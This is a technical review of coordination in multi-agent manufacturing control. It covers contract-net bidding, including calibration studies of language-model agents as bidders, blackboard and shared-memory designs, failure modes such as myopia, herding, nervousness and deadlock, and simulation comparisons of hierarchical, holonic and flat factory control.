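A contract net needs accurate bids. Machine agents in one factory calculate finishing times from their own schedules and usually have no incentive to bid falsely. Their errors come mostly from over-commitment or outdated data. When the machines belong to different companies, as in a network of heat-treatment plants, owners may also gain from false bids.

The Leuven system needs an accurate shared record. If an order reserved three routes and used only one, the machines on the other two would look busy and other orders would avoid them. A misleading reservation affects every order that consults the machine until the reservation lapses, not just a single award as a misleading bid would.

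The record also has to be up to date. Reservations that expire slowly leave machines holding time for orders that have gone elsewhere, while those that expire quickly need constant renewal. Even accurate information can cause problems if many orders act on it at once, for example by all moving to mill 1 when mill 2 fails. To prevent this, Holvoet and Valckenaers let an order switch only when the expected gain passes a threshold, and then only with a certain probability. Most orders therefore stay put long enough to see what happens to the few that move.

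### Language models as bidders

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the contract net to language-model agents almost unchanged. A manager announces a task, and other agents reply with an estimated completion time, their confidence and the resources they need. A mill's agent can calculate its finishing time from an agenda, but a language model has to judge how well it will do on a task it hasn't tried.

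Fradkin and Krishnan tested this ability on 93 real issues from open-source software projects. They asked six models, all since superseded, to estimate their chance of solving each issue in one attempt and how many tokens they would use. The models solved 75% to 81% of the issues, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Their token estimates were worse. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

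Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated the lowest payment at which each model would expect to break even:

bid = (token cost + penalty for failure × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the model's stated chance of success, and the penalty was $2. Gemini 3 Pro Preview stated about 93% on average, and GPT-5.2 about 63%. At those averages, their bids on a task that costs 10 cents in tokens would be about $0.26 and $1.33. Both models solved 81% of the issues, so both should have bid about $0.60. In simulated auctions with a random price limit of up to $1, Gemini won 85% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 5%.

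In a live test on 50 of the issues, the six models bid against each other, and a different model made a second attempt if the first failed. This market solved 29 issues, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone with two attempts. To test whether the bidding was responsible, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced it with a central router, a language model that assigned the issues to the same six workers. The router solved 27, while a rerun of the market solved 23.

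The variety of models therefore seems to have helped more than the bidding did. In the rerun, Gemini's overconfident bids won work that other models were better suited to. When each model received a summary of its past results before bidding, the market solved 28 issues. All these comparisons are uncertain, though, because the two runs of the same market differed by six solved issues.

*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) corrects the models' confidence before comparing bids. A planner divides a question into steps, and each candidate model gives its confidence in each step. Agora converts this into an estimated probability of success, p, using the models' record on similar tasks. The bid is p^γ − β × cost, and the highest bid wins. A γ below 1 makes small differences between high probabilities matter less, and β sets the weight of cost.

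With β close to zero and two models to choose from, Agora scored 71.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68.1% for the stronger model alone. On the AIME mathematics competition, Agora scored 93.3% and the stronger model 89.5%, a gap of about one problem in 30. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Agora barely improved on the stronger model, scoring 44.4% against 44.2%. Zhou and colleagues had based the correction on competitive programming, and they suggest it was poorly suited to scientific code.

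*IEMAS* (2026) describes an auction in which clients and agents both state prices, but the platform first predicts each agent's cost, speed and quality, so it doesn't have to rely on agents to judge their own abilities. This also brings the design closer to central scheduling, because bids add less information when the platform can already predict which agents will do well.

Bidding is also more expensive for language models than for machines. Agora makes one extra model call for every candidate at every step, so 12 candidates and 50 steps would require 600 calls, not counting the work itself. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for AI agents, found that contracts for single tasks weren't worth arranging, and used batches of ten. Smith's advice to contract out only large tasks still applies, with "large" now measured against the price of a model call.

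### Blackboards and shared memory

A blackboard lets agents volunteer for tasks without bidding. It comes from earlier AI systems, in which specialist programs watched a shared board and added partial solutions when they could. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) notes that the specialists needed information only about the state of the problem, not about one another.

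Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, tried this on questions that require finding the right files in a large collection. Each helper agent looked after a group of files, and another could search the web. In one version, the main agent assigned requests to particular helpers. In the other, it posted requests on a board, and any helper that could contribute replied. The main agent then decided which replies to use. The average scores on three benchmarks were:

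| Model | Central assignment | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

The blackboard took about as long as central assignment but cost about 1.8 times as much. Every helper considers every request, so part of the improvement may come from consulting more helpers. But the main agent often can't tell which helpers to ask. In one case, three of eight helpers replied, and together they had all the files needed.

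Language-model agents can also coordinate through traces without being told to. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store for notes. Two of them each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result. Their instructions described the store as an aid to their own work and never mentioned other agents. In one trial, one agent saved 34 and the other saved 39. Both checked the store again, and each found the other's number and submitted the correct product, 1,326.

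The pair succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. They never succeeded with private stores. When the instructions left out a sentence telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting, the number of trials in which GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's notes fell from 50 to 1. The agents had looked at the store once, when it was still empty, and didn't return. Exploring and intention agents in the Leuven system avoid this problem by repeating their visits at regular intervals.

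Entries in the store were also unsigned. In the same trial, the other two agents saved different answers under the same name, and the second answer overwrote the first. The agent that had written 52 then read back 77. It recognised the mistake and submitted 52, but it might not have noticed with a harder problem. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend treating any shared store as a communication channel, giving agents separate areas within it, and logging its use.

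Signatures wouldn't remove outdated notes. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) deals with this by having agents work on a shared product and respond to signals that fade over time. A task database like the one Anthropic's 1,000 agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem could similarly let claims on tasks expire. If a worker stopped without releasing its task, another worker could then take over.

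## How reasonable local decisions produce system-wide failures

A shop can perform badly even if every bid is honest and every reservation is up to date. Agents may decide without allowing for the effects on others or on later work (myopia). They may revise their decisions so often that no plan stays in place (nervousness), all make the same choice at once (herding), or block one another completely (deadlock). Some systems become chaotic, so nobody can predict their behaviour far ahead. Researchers found remedies, but each uses time or capacity, or reduces the agents' freedom.

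### Myopia

Two jobs arrive together in a shop with two machines. Their processing times are:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Job B | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

Job A's agent chooses first and takes machine 1, where A will finish soonest. Job B's agent can wait for machine 1 and finish at minute 8, or use machine 2 and finish at minute 12. It waits, so the makespan is 8 minutes. If A had gone to machine 2, both jobs would have started at once. A would have finished one minute later and B four minutes earlier, reducing the makespan to 5 minutes.

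A's agent had no information about B, and even if it had known B's times, it would have had no reason to give up a minute. Zambrano Rey (2014), in *Reducing myopic behavior in FMS control*, calls this social myopia, which occurs when an agent lacks information about the others or the computing power to use it. (An FMS is a flexible manufacturing system, a group of computer-controlled machines linked by automatic transport.) Temporal myopia occurs when an agent has too little time to look for alternatives or can't estimate the later consequences of a choice.

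Furnaces are prone to temporal myopia because, as Van Brussel and Valckenaers point out, a full one costs almost the same to run as a partly full one. Suppose a treatment takes four hours and the furnace holds ten baskets. Three baskets are ready at 8:00, and seven more will arrive at 9:00. An agent that only tries to keep its furnace busy will start at 8:00, finishing the first three baskets at 12:00 and the other seven at 16:00. If it waited an hour, all ten would be finished at 13:00, and the plant would pay for one run instead of two.

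Factories made short-sighted scheduling decisions before they used agents. Most rank jobs by simple priority rules, such as shortest job first, which use only current, local information. Zambrano Rey explains that these rules are popular because they quickly give a workable answer, even in a complicated shop. Finding the best answer takes far longer. Two jobs can be allocated to two machines in four ways, but 20 jobs can be allocated to five machines in about 95 trillion ways, even before considering the order of the jobs. After a disturbance, the shop loses output while the search runs, so a fairly good answer now can be worth more than the best answer in ten minutes.

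One remedy is to have agents plan further ahead. *An approach for temporal myopia reduction in Heterarchical Control Architectures* (Zambrano, Pach and colleagues, 2011) splits the control system into two layers. In the virtual layer, product agents plan for the performance of the whole shop. The physical products follow these plans unless they detect a change in conditions.

*The control of myopic behavior in semi-heterarchical production systems* (Zambrano Rey, Pach and colleagues, 2013) also addresses social myopia. Its agents plan over a longer period and look for a consensus between their own objectives and those of the shop. In simulations of allocating work to machines, these agents outperformed agents that only reacted to current conditions. In the two-job example, A's agent would choose machine 2 if it gave B's time more than a quarter of the weight it gave its own.

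A supervisor can also intervene. The article *Reducing myopic behavior in FMS control* (Zambrano Rey, Bonte and colleagues, 2014) describes a supervisor that simulates possible decisions from the current state of the shop. It calculates how each decision would turn out for the individual agents and for the whole shop, and an optimisation program uses the results to improve the next proposals. The researchers set up the supervisor for a real assembly cell and tested it in simulation, where it reduced myopia.

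They measured myopia by the variance of completion times. In the two-job example, finishing at minutes 4 and 8 gives a variance of 4, while finishing at minutes 4 and 5 gives 0.25. This is useful when jobs should finish close together, for instance because they ship together. But it doesn't measure speed, since two jobs that both finished at minute 20 would have a variance of zero.

Like POLLUX's upper level, such a supervisor needs time and an accurate model, and it reduces the agents' autonomy. In *A holonic approach to myopic behavior correction for the allocation process*, Zambrano Rey, Aissani and colleagues object that the mediators normally used against myopia bring holonic control closer to hierarchy than to heterarchy. They explored using the nesting of holons inside other holons instead.

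### Herding on old information

More information about other agents can reduce myopia, but it can also lead to herding. Suppose a shop has two identical machines that each finish five jobs a minute, and ten jobs arrive every minute. A display shows how long each queue was one minute ago, and every job joins the queue that looks shorter. The queues start at 4 and 6 jobs, the same lengths as a minute earlier.

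| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Machine 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

In the first minute, all ten jobs join machine 1. Its queue is now much longer, but the display still shows 4 and 6, so the next ten jobs join it too. Then new jobs switch to machine 2 and overshoot in the other direction. From minute 5, the queues swing from 0/15 to 15/0 and back every six minutes. If the jobs had split evenly, the queues would have stayed at 4 and 6.

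The swings also waste capacity. During the first five minutes, the machines run out of work at times, and the shop loses five jobs' worth of output. It can never catch up, because new arrivals need its full capacity. Fifteen jobs are now waiting instead of ten, and the average wait rises from about 1 minute to 1.5.

If the display were accurate at the start of each minute, the queues would alternate between 4/6 and 9/1, and neither machine would run out of work. Faster updates therefore help. But *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) points out that extra messages can't make information more recent than the network's minimum delay allows, and that agents have to spend effort processing them.

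Another option is to have fewer agents react. Suppose eight of every ten jobs split evenly and only two follow the display. The queues then move between 4/6 and 6/4, and both machines stay busy. But the system responds more slowly to a real imbalance. If a breakdown leaves one queue 20 jobs longer than the other, ten reacting jobs a minute can close the gap in two minutes, while two a minute need ten minutes.

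Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, studied the same failure in a model of several servers that offer identical services to independent clients. The servers' operator can't control how the clients choose, but can influence the information they act on. Klein and colleagues found that selectively spreading false information about the queues reduced the oscillations and improved performance under a wide range of conditions. One drawback is that some clients join a worse queue than they needed to. The false figures also can't be used for other purposes, such as scheduling maintenance. In a factory, where one company designs all the agents, it would be simpler to build some randomness into their choices.

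### Nervousness and damping

Unlike herding, which takes many agents, nervousness can begin with one order that keeps changing its route. The term comes from material requirements planning, the calculation of which parts a factory needs and when. Planners noticed that low-level plans could keep changing even when the master schedule hardly changed. *A Nervousness Regulator Framework for Dynamic Hybrid Control Architectures* (Jimenez, Bekrar and colleagues, 2016) uses the word for decisions that change erratically and leave a system too little time to settle.

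In the Leuven system, an order that changes its route alters the load forecasts on both the old and new routes, which may lead other orders to change theirs. News of each change also takes time to spread. If every order responds to every small improvement, the forecasts soon become too unreliable for orders to choose well.

Under Leuven's rule, an order switches routes only for gains above a threshold, and then only some of the time. This limits such reactions but makes orders slower to move to better routes. Suppose an order reviews its route every five minutes and switches with a probability of 0.1. On average, it will move to a better route 45 minutes after finding it. A probability of 0.5 would cut the delay to five minutes, but half of the orders that found the route would then move there together. The threshold also means that an order never takes a gain that falls just below it.

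Jimenez and colleagues tested a random rule of this kind in a simulation of an assembly cell in Valenciennes, with seven workstations and seven jobs. Each job found its way by one of two rules. It could go to the first available machine, or choose one by availability and distance. This gave 128 combinations of rules, which the researchers ranked by makespan. Every 20 time units, a switching program could move the cell to a combination two places higher or lower in the ranking, depending on how many jobs were heading for the same machine. A regulator drew a random number between 0 and 1 before each switch, and blocked the switch if the number was above 0.9. The results were:

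| Control | Makespan in time units |
|---|---|
| No switching | 607 |
| Switching | 509.40 (average) |
| Switching with the regulator | 473.76 (average) |

The regulator reduced the average makespan by 7%. This is surprisingly large for a rule that blocks one switch in ten, because a run of about 500 time units has only about 25 chances to switch. The researchers ran each switching version 30 times, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). They acknowledge that they didn't show that constant switching causes nervousness, or that jobs changed their intentions less often under the regulator.

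The benefit of switching itself was larger, at 16%. But the cell started with the combination ranked 80th, and if the run without switching kept that combination, a better fixed combination would have reduced the measured benefit. The reasoning about delays therefore supports damping more strongly than this experiment does.

A fixed probability is also as likely to block a useful switch as a harmful one. In *Nervousness in dynamic self-organized holonic multi-agent systems* (2012), Barbosa and colleagues, who later developed ADACOR2's nervousness stabiliser, proposed a more responsive regulator. They borrowed it from industrial process control, where regulators commonly respond to the size of the current error, the total of past errors and how fast the error is changing. Such a regulator can leave a calm system alone and intervene more strongly as changes become too frequent, but engineers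 have to tune three settings instead of one.

*How To Calm Hyperactive Agents* (Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues, 2003) describes a scheme based on insect pheromones. Each agent adjusts its own level of activity while the system runs, without a central regulator.

### Deadlock

Suppose two stations each have one machine and one buffer space for a waiting part. Some parts go from station 1 to station 2, and others go the opposite way. Each station accepts a part whenever it has room. Eventually, each station holds two parts that need the other station next. The finished part on each machine has nowhere to go, so both machines stop.

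In a deadlock, each agent in a circle waits for something the next one holds, such as a buffer place or a lock on a shared file. Deadlock requires four conditions at once: only one agent can use the thing at a time, agents keep what they have while waiting for more, nobody can take it from them, and the waiting forms a circle. Engineers can prevent deadlock by removing any one condition.

In the example, they could admit only three parts at a time, which would always leave one of the four places free so the parts could keep moving. The drawback is that the free place might otherwise hold work. The right limit is also harder to find in a large plant, where parts follow many overlapping routes.

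Another approach is to let deadlocks happen, then detect and undo them. Van Brussel and Valckenaers say this is difficult for mobile robots, even in one particular layout. They prefer reservations, like the time slots that got the two wheelchairs through the narrow corridor. Without time slots, the wheelchairs had ended up in livelock, where agents keep acting but make no progress. Reservations also let a robot forecast when the corridor will be free, so it can compare waiting with taking a longer route. However, a robot may have to wait outside an empty corridor if another has reserved it and is running late.

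Expiring reservations don't prevent deadlock by themselves. A reservation can lapse, but a part already on a machine has to stay there until another place is free. An order that reserves only its next machine can therefore still get stuck. To avoid this, it has to reserve a path to a place where it can wait without blocking other orders.

### From oscillation to chaos

The two queues in the herding example swing regularly, so someone who watched them long enough could predict them. A chaotic system can't be predicted this way, even if its rules involve no chance, because tiny differences grow until two runs that started almost identically have little in common. In a chaotic shop, a part that arrived one second late could change the sequence of jobs hours later.

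In 1988 Huberman and Hogg introduced computational ecosystems, models in which many agents choose between resources using old information. Youssefmir and Huberman use this approach in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* (1995). With two resources and very many agents, a simple equation describes how use changes:

df/dt = α(ρ − f)

Here f is the share of agents using resource 1, α is how often an agent reconsiders its choice, and ρ is the share of agents that would prefer resource 1 given the information available. Because that information is old, ρ depends on how many agents used the resource some time ago.

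Suppose crowding makes a resource less attractive, so that each extra percentage point of use reduces ρ by s points. If s is 1 or less, small disturbances die out whatever the delay. If s is greater than 1, they die out only when the delay is shorter than:

arccos(−1/s) / (α√(s² − 1))

For agents that reconsider once a minute on average, the longest safe delay is about 73 seconds when s is 2 and about 22 seconds when s is 5. Agents with a higher s react more strongly, so they need fresher information. With longer delays, the system starts to oscillate. It can become chaotic if the payoffs are more complicated, such as when a resource works better as more agents share it, up to a point.

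*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar threshold for agents that learn from experience. It attributes the instability to the agents' reaction to delayed signals, not to learning. It also cites a 2012 result by Iijima, in which one class of systems stayed stable regardless of the delay. Delay is therefore not always harmful, which is also true in the equation when s is low. In the 1990s Parunak and VanderBok observed that variable delays play a key role in unwanted behaviour. Variable delays are harder to deal with than fixed ones because a damping rule that suits a short delay may be too weak for a long one.

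Hogg and Huberman found that they could stabilise a computational ecosystem by letting agents choose between strategies for interpreting information. In the queue example, a job that expected others to crowd into the queue that looked shorter could join the one that looked longer. This would often save time while most jobs followed the display. As more jobs did this, the swings would shrink, and if half followed each strategy, the machines would get equal work.

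This remedy can fail once the queues are steady, because neither strategy then has an advantage and nothing keeps the mix of strategies stable. Youssefmir and Huberman found that agents kept exploring different mixes, which caused bursts of instability before the system settled again. A factory that relied on this remedy could run smoothly for a long time and then become erratic without any outside disturbance.

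### Making flat control predictable

Unpredictability is a serious objection to heterarchy. *Closed-loop real-time cooperative decision-making dynamics in heterarchical manufacturing systems* concedes that engineers have a poor understanding of how the decisions of highly autonomous agents interact, and that the results can be unreliable without a master controller. Duffie and Prabhu responded by designing agents simple enough to analyse mathematically. In *Heterarchical control of highly distributed manufacturing systems* (1996), they discuss the potential for chaos and describe a method that can guarantee stability by controlling when parts arrive at a machine.

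Each part's agent compares the predicted finishing time with the due time and adjusts the planned arrival:

rate of change of arrival = k × (due time − predicted finishing time)

The agent plans a later arrival if the part would finish early, and an earlier arrival if it would finish late. The constant k determines how fast the agent responds.

Suppose two parts each need two hours on a lathe and are both due at noon. A part on its own would settle on arriving at 10:00. With two parts, the one second in line would finish late, so its agent plans an earlier arrival until it overtakes the other. The other part's agent then does the same. Both planned arrivals settle around 9:00, with one part finishing at 11:00 and the other at 13:00. Among schedules that run the parts back to back, this one minimizes the total squared deviation from noon. Neither agent has calculated this compromise, but an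 engineer can work it out before the system runs.

Queues make the mathematics difficult. Moving a part's arrival earlier doesn't change its finishing time while another part occupies the machine, but when it overtakes the other part, its finishing time jumps by two hours. *Nonlinear dynamics in distributed arrival time control of heterarchical manufacturing systems* (1999) deals with these jumps for any number of parts on one machine and gives formulas for where their arrival times will settle.

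The value of k matters most when agents adjust in steps. Suppose a lone part's agent corrects its plan by k times the error at each step. If k is 0.5, the error halves every time. If k is 2.5, the error changes sign and grows by half, so the plan overshoots its target by more at each step. Prabhu (2000) derived settings that keep the whole system within bounds under disturbances, and examined changed due dates and the arrival of many parts at once.

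*Modelling and performance of distributed algorithm for scheduling* (2003) extends the analysis to different machines working in parallel and to flow shops, where every job visits the machines in the same order. In some cases the system could settle into more than one state, so the researchers had to approximate the average arrival times.

This work shows that engineers can make flat control predictable if they restrict what the agents do, in this case to adjusting one number by one rule. According to *Performance of nonlinear distributed arrival time controllers in part-driven heterarchical manufacturing systems*, simple controllers of this type came close to the lowest possible variance in deviations from due dates. But agents that can also bid, reroute and negotiate would need a different analysis.

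### Why sound subsystems conflict

Designers can also build in failures long before a system runs. *On the Design of Complex Emergent Systems* (Valckenaers, Van Brussel and colleagues, 2002) explains this using sets of possible states of the world. A problem defines a set of acceptable states, such as those in which goods cross France on time. A solution narrows the set, because its builders have to make choices that the problem leaves open. Railway builders, for example, have to choose one gap between the rails, though many others would have worked.

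Other countries make their own choices when they build railways. Engineers can join these networks to the French one without undoing earlier work only if, at every moment, at least one state fits the French solution, the other countries' solution and the needs of international transport. Different track widths or power supplies can make this impossible, and passengers then have to change trains at the border, even though each railway solves the problem its builders had in mind.

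Valckenaers and colleagues call the accumulated difficulty of undoing such choices "inertia" and argue that designers can limit it. Engineers have to choose a track width before they build the first locomotive, but they don't have to write it into the control software too. The researchers find it ironic that software, supposedly the flexible part of an automated factory, often makes the factory rigid in this way.

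They offer two new principles. The first is to prefer stable constraints, which will hold in every situation the system is likely to encounter, such as the standard mains voltage. Two-digit years were an unstable constraint. So was the acceleration limit in one rocket navigation program, which the designers had based on the rocket model of the time. Nobody noticed the limit, and the first rocket of the next generation crashed. The second principle is that each decision that imposes an unstable constraint needs its own justification, even if an earlier decision already imposed the same constraint.

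Keeping options open can be expensive. The night train between Paris and Madrid, for example, could run on tracks of different widths, but it cost too much for wider use. The principles suit control software better, because the factory supplies many stable constraints. Valckenaers and colleagues recommend building the software mainly from agents that each represent a real thing, such as a conveyor belt. Real things exist together, so accurate descriptions of them can't contradict one another. Van Brussel and Valckenaers credit the underlying idea to the software designer Jackson, who realised that users' requirements change more than the part of the world they concern.

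Accurate descriptions don't prevent herding or deadlock, though. The display in the queue example gave correct figures a minute late, and both stations in the deadlock had exact information about how much room they had. Valckenaers and colleagues accept that a complete system needs further mechanisms to balance loads, form batches and avoid deadlocks.

They also distinguish one-shot problems, such as producing a schedule, from going concerns, such as controlling a factory, which never reach a final answer. Most optimisation software solves one-shot problems. If a scheduler starts afresh every few minutes, nothing keeps each new plan close to the previous one, so it can cause nervousness even if every plan is optimal. To prevent this, designers can make the scheduler's objective penalise changes to the plan.

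The remedies for these failures can become unstable constraints. A limit of three parts suits a shop with four places, and the right switching probability depends on the number of orders and the delay. If engineers scatter these numbers through the software, a plant may keep using the old values after it adds a machine or a faster network.

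## Central, layered and flat control compared in factory tests

Flat control can fail through herding or deadlock, but it isn't necessarily worse than the alternatives. To compare them, researchers had different forms of control run the same plant, usually in simulation. They tested three long-standing claims: that hierarchy finds better schedules but is too rigid, that flat control (heterarchy) adapts quickly but can't guarantee the overall result, and that holonic control combines good schedules with quick reactions.

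The experiments support part of each claim. Several also suggest that the rule for choosing a machine matters more than whether a central computer or an agent applies it.

### Early arguments without measurements

In the second half of the 1980s, Duffie, Piper and their colleagues developed an experimental manufacturing system in which the parts had agents that exchanged messages with robots, machines and people to decide what happened next. The researchers reported that this made the control software simpler, more tolerant of faults, and quicker and cheaper to develop. But they didn't measure how well the different architectures performed, as So (1995) objects in *Effect of Control Architectures on Automated Guided Vehicle Systems*, and software that is easy to write can still produce poor schedules.

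Jones and Saleh (1990), in *The Cell as Part of a Manufacturing System*, defended hierarchy, drawing on a prototype factory at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They accepted that in most hierarchies, lower controllers had little authority to react to events and could exchange data only with their supervisor. They attributed the data restriction to using one cable for both commands and data, which forced a supervisor to send a machine everything it needed along with each command. The prototype's designers separated the two, so any controllers could share data while commands still followed the hierarchy. Researchers there had also begun to make the hierarchy less rigid by letting lower controllers choose how to complete their jobs.

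Jones and Saleh also observed that engineers had no quantitative way to compare hierarchical designs and that researchers had demonstrated flat control only in the laboratory.

Cantamessa (1997), in *Hierarchical and heterarchical behaviour in agent-based manufacturing systems*, pointed out that designers can build hierarchical behaviour into agents, so that a chain of command forms and changes as the system runs. The paper's simulation results were only preliminary. But because a system made of agents isn't necessarily flat, later tests that compare agents with a conventional scheduler may not be comparing heterarchy with hierarchy.

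When researchers began to measure performance, they sometimes found only small differences. In van de Mortel-Fronczak's simulation of one production cell, hierarchical and flat control performed equally well under ideal conditions.

### Separating the rule from the structure

Systems with different structures usually also follow different decision rules, which makes them hard to compare. In the earlier example of myopia, job A could give up one minute to save job B four. A central computer could allocate the two jobs, or the jobs' own agents could do it. The makespan depends only on the rule they use:

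| Rule | Central computer | Job agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each job in turn takes the earliest finish | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Job A also allows for the delay to job B | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

If an experimenter gave the central computer the simpler rule and the agents the one that takes more into account, flat control would appear to be three minutes faster. Swapping the rules would make central control appear faster by the same margin, because the whole difference in both cases would come from the rules.

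In *Evaluating alternative manufacturing control strategies using a benchmark system*, Brennan and O (2002) connected an agent-based controller to a simulated plant and studied how routing and sequencing decisions affected its performance under disturbances. In 2004, they compared several control structures, starting each with the same simple, local decision rule. While the rule stayed fixed, the choice of structure didn't affect performance, but changing the characteristics of the individual decision-makers did.

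This is good evidence that a central structure has no advantage in itself. But a local rule uses little information, so a central controller that follows one can't benefit from its view of the whole plant. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a central controller with a better rule would perform better. Structure also affects which rules are practical, since job A's agent can allow for job B only if it has access to B's processing times.

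Windt, Becker and colleagues (2010), in *A classification pattern for autonomous control methods in logistics*, tested the effect of the rule more directly. They simulated plants with three to nine parallel production lines. Each line had as many machines as the plant had lines, so the largest plant had 81 machines. The plants made three products, and orders arrived at a varying rate. They ran six decision rules with and without breakdowns, and averaged five runs for each result.

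Four of the rules performed similarly, while the other two did clearly worse on most measures. Under one of the weaker rules, parts followed scent-like traces left by earlier parts. Under the other, they went to the machine where earlier parts of the same type had spent the least time on average. Both relied on past data, which may no longer apply when orders change. Two of the better rules also used past data, but they looked several steps ahead.

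Central controllers had very different roles under the four better rules. Under one, machines bargained with a central management agent for jobs. Under another, each part estimated the queues and chose its own machine. These two rules performed about equally well, which fits Brennan and O's result.

### The ADACOR2 benchmark

Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues, in *Behavioural validation of the ADACOR2 Self-organized Holonic Multi-Agent Manufacturing System*, compared holonic control with both central and flat control. They simulated a cell of seven machines, where shuttles on a conveyor carried parts between assembly steps. The parts were letters, assembled into the products BELT, LATE and AIP, and each batch contained 6 to 29 letters. In the runs with disturbances, machine 2 stopped for 60 seconds after every fourth job.

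Four forms of control ran each scenario 30 times. The hierarchical version always followed an optimised schedule from above, while in the heterarchical version the agents were completely autonomous. The other two were the original ADACOR, which switches to negotiation after a disturbance, and its successor ADACOR2. Barbosa and colleagues compared their makespans:

| Form of control | Without breakdowns | With breakdowns | Slowdown due to breakdowns |
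|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Joint best | Behind both ADACOR versions | Largest |
| Heterarchical | Worst | Behind both ADACOR versions | Smallest |
| ADACOR | Joint best | Second | In between |
| ADACOR2 | Joint best | Best | In between, but smaller than ADACOR's |

The results match what supporters of holonic control had predicted. Flat control was the least affected by breakdowns, but it had the longest makespans to begin with. A smaller slowdown doesn't necessarily mean a system finishes sooner. For example, if one system's makespan rises from 500 to 520 seconds and another's from 400 to 480, the first loses less time but is still slower.

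ADACOR2's advantage shrank as the cell became busier. Barbosa and colleagues report that it cut the average makespan by 91 seconds for a batch of one BELT and one AIP with ten shuttles, by 23 seconds for the same batch with four shuttles, and by 15 seconds for the largest batch. They suggest that they should have retuned the agents for each scenario, and that heavy traffic may leave agents with fewer useful choices. If traffic is the reason, the benefit could be small in a busy factory.

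ADACOR2 also had a decision rule that may explain some of its success. Its agents could switch between a contract net and a "potential field". In the field, each machine sends out a signal for every operation it offers. The signal can reflect the machine's workload and weakens with distance, and a part goes wherever the signal for its next operation is strongest. The other systems did not have this rule, so the tests cannot show whether the rule or the holonic structure caused the improvement.

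The hierarchical system may have been at a disadvantage as well. Barbosa and colleagues attribute its large slowdown to the time the top level needed to compute a new plan, so a faster scheduler would have reduced the slowdown. The breakdowns were regular, and a central scheduler designed to detect the pattern could have planned around them.

### Flat control at Bristol

*Anarchic Manufacturing* (Ma, Nassehi and Snider, 2019) tested a factory with no central control or oversight. Each job has a budget and buys work from machines through a version of the contract net. For example, a job with 200 units of currency and two operations left allows 100 for each, and at first accepts prices up to 90. A machine's opening price rises with its utilisation, from a fifth of its maximum when idle to the full maximum when always busy. A machine with a maximum of 160 that has been busy half the time therefore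 opens at 96. The job then raises its limit and the machine lowers its price until they agree or the job looks elsewhere.

The central scheduler used for comparison took jobs in order of arrival and sent each to the next available machine. When a machine failed, or stood idle while jobs were waiting, it immediately redistributed the waiting jobs. Ma and colleagues assumed that the scheduler had perfect information and needed no time to compute.

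They first compared the two systems on four standard scheduling problems with 15 to 50 jobs, 15 or 20 machines, and no disturbances. The flat system's makespan was about 6% shorter than the central system's but 25% longer than the published lower bound, a time that no schedule can beat. The central system's makespan was therefore about a third above that bound. Even the best possible schedules may not reach the bound, but the gap is large enough to suggest that both systems were far from optimal.

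This result contradicts the usual claim that central planning suits problems without disturbances. The central system had perfect information about the plant but lost because its rule, taking jobs in order of arrival, made little use of that information.

Ma and colleagues then simulated a shop with 12 to 15 machines and jobs that each needed two operations. They varied how fast jobs arrived, how much processing times differed, and how much capacity the shop lost to failures, up to a third. They ran 18 combinations of settings six times each, and measured throughput, its variability, and the time jobs spent in the shop. As disturbances increased, neither central nor flat control clearly improved relative to the other. The researchers concluded that flat control was as robust as central control but not inherently more flexible, contrary to a common belief in the field.

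This conclusion rests on how the gap between the systems changed as conditions got worse. That tests whether one system tolerates disturbances better, but not whether both produce the same amount. The central system had an unrealistic advantage because it could reschedule instantly, but its simple rule was a serious handicap. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that central control is always too rigid, but weaker evidence about how flat control would compare with a good scheduler that takes time to run.

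The flat system improved when Ma and colleagues let its jobs communicate with machines across 86% of the shop instead of about a quarter of it. Limited information therefore caused part of flat control's weakness in this test, and better communication can fix that without adding a supervisor.

### Changing from one product to another

In *Anarchic manufacturing*, Ma, Frantzén and colleagues (2020) studied the harder problem of a plant replacing one product with another. The new product starts at 30% of normal efficiency, with a 40% chance of a machine failure before each operation. Both figures improve as the plant gains experience. Jobs can form temporary groups and pool their money to pay a machine to change over to their product.

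This time the flat system had two central rivals. The flexible one sent each job to the shortest queue among suitable machines and moved waiting jobs if a machine failed. The other divided the plant into fixed cells, each with one machine of every type, and gave most cells a single product. Jobs couldn't leave their cell, even when one of its machines was out of service. Ma and colleagues ran every setting 50 times and compared the backlogs of unfinished work:

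| Condition | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Each repair takes 80 hours | Flat | Fixed cells |
| 16 machines make equal amounts of both products for a long period | Fixed cells | Flat and flexible central, about equal |
| The plant switches products overnight | Both central systems, about equal | Flat |
| A smaller plant has only one machine for some operations | Usually both central systems | Flat |

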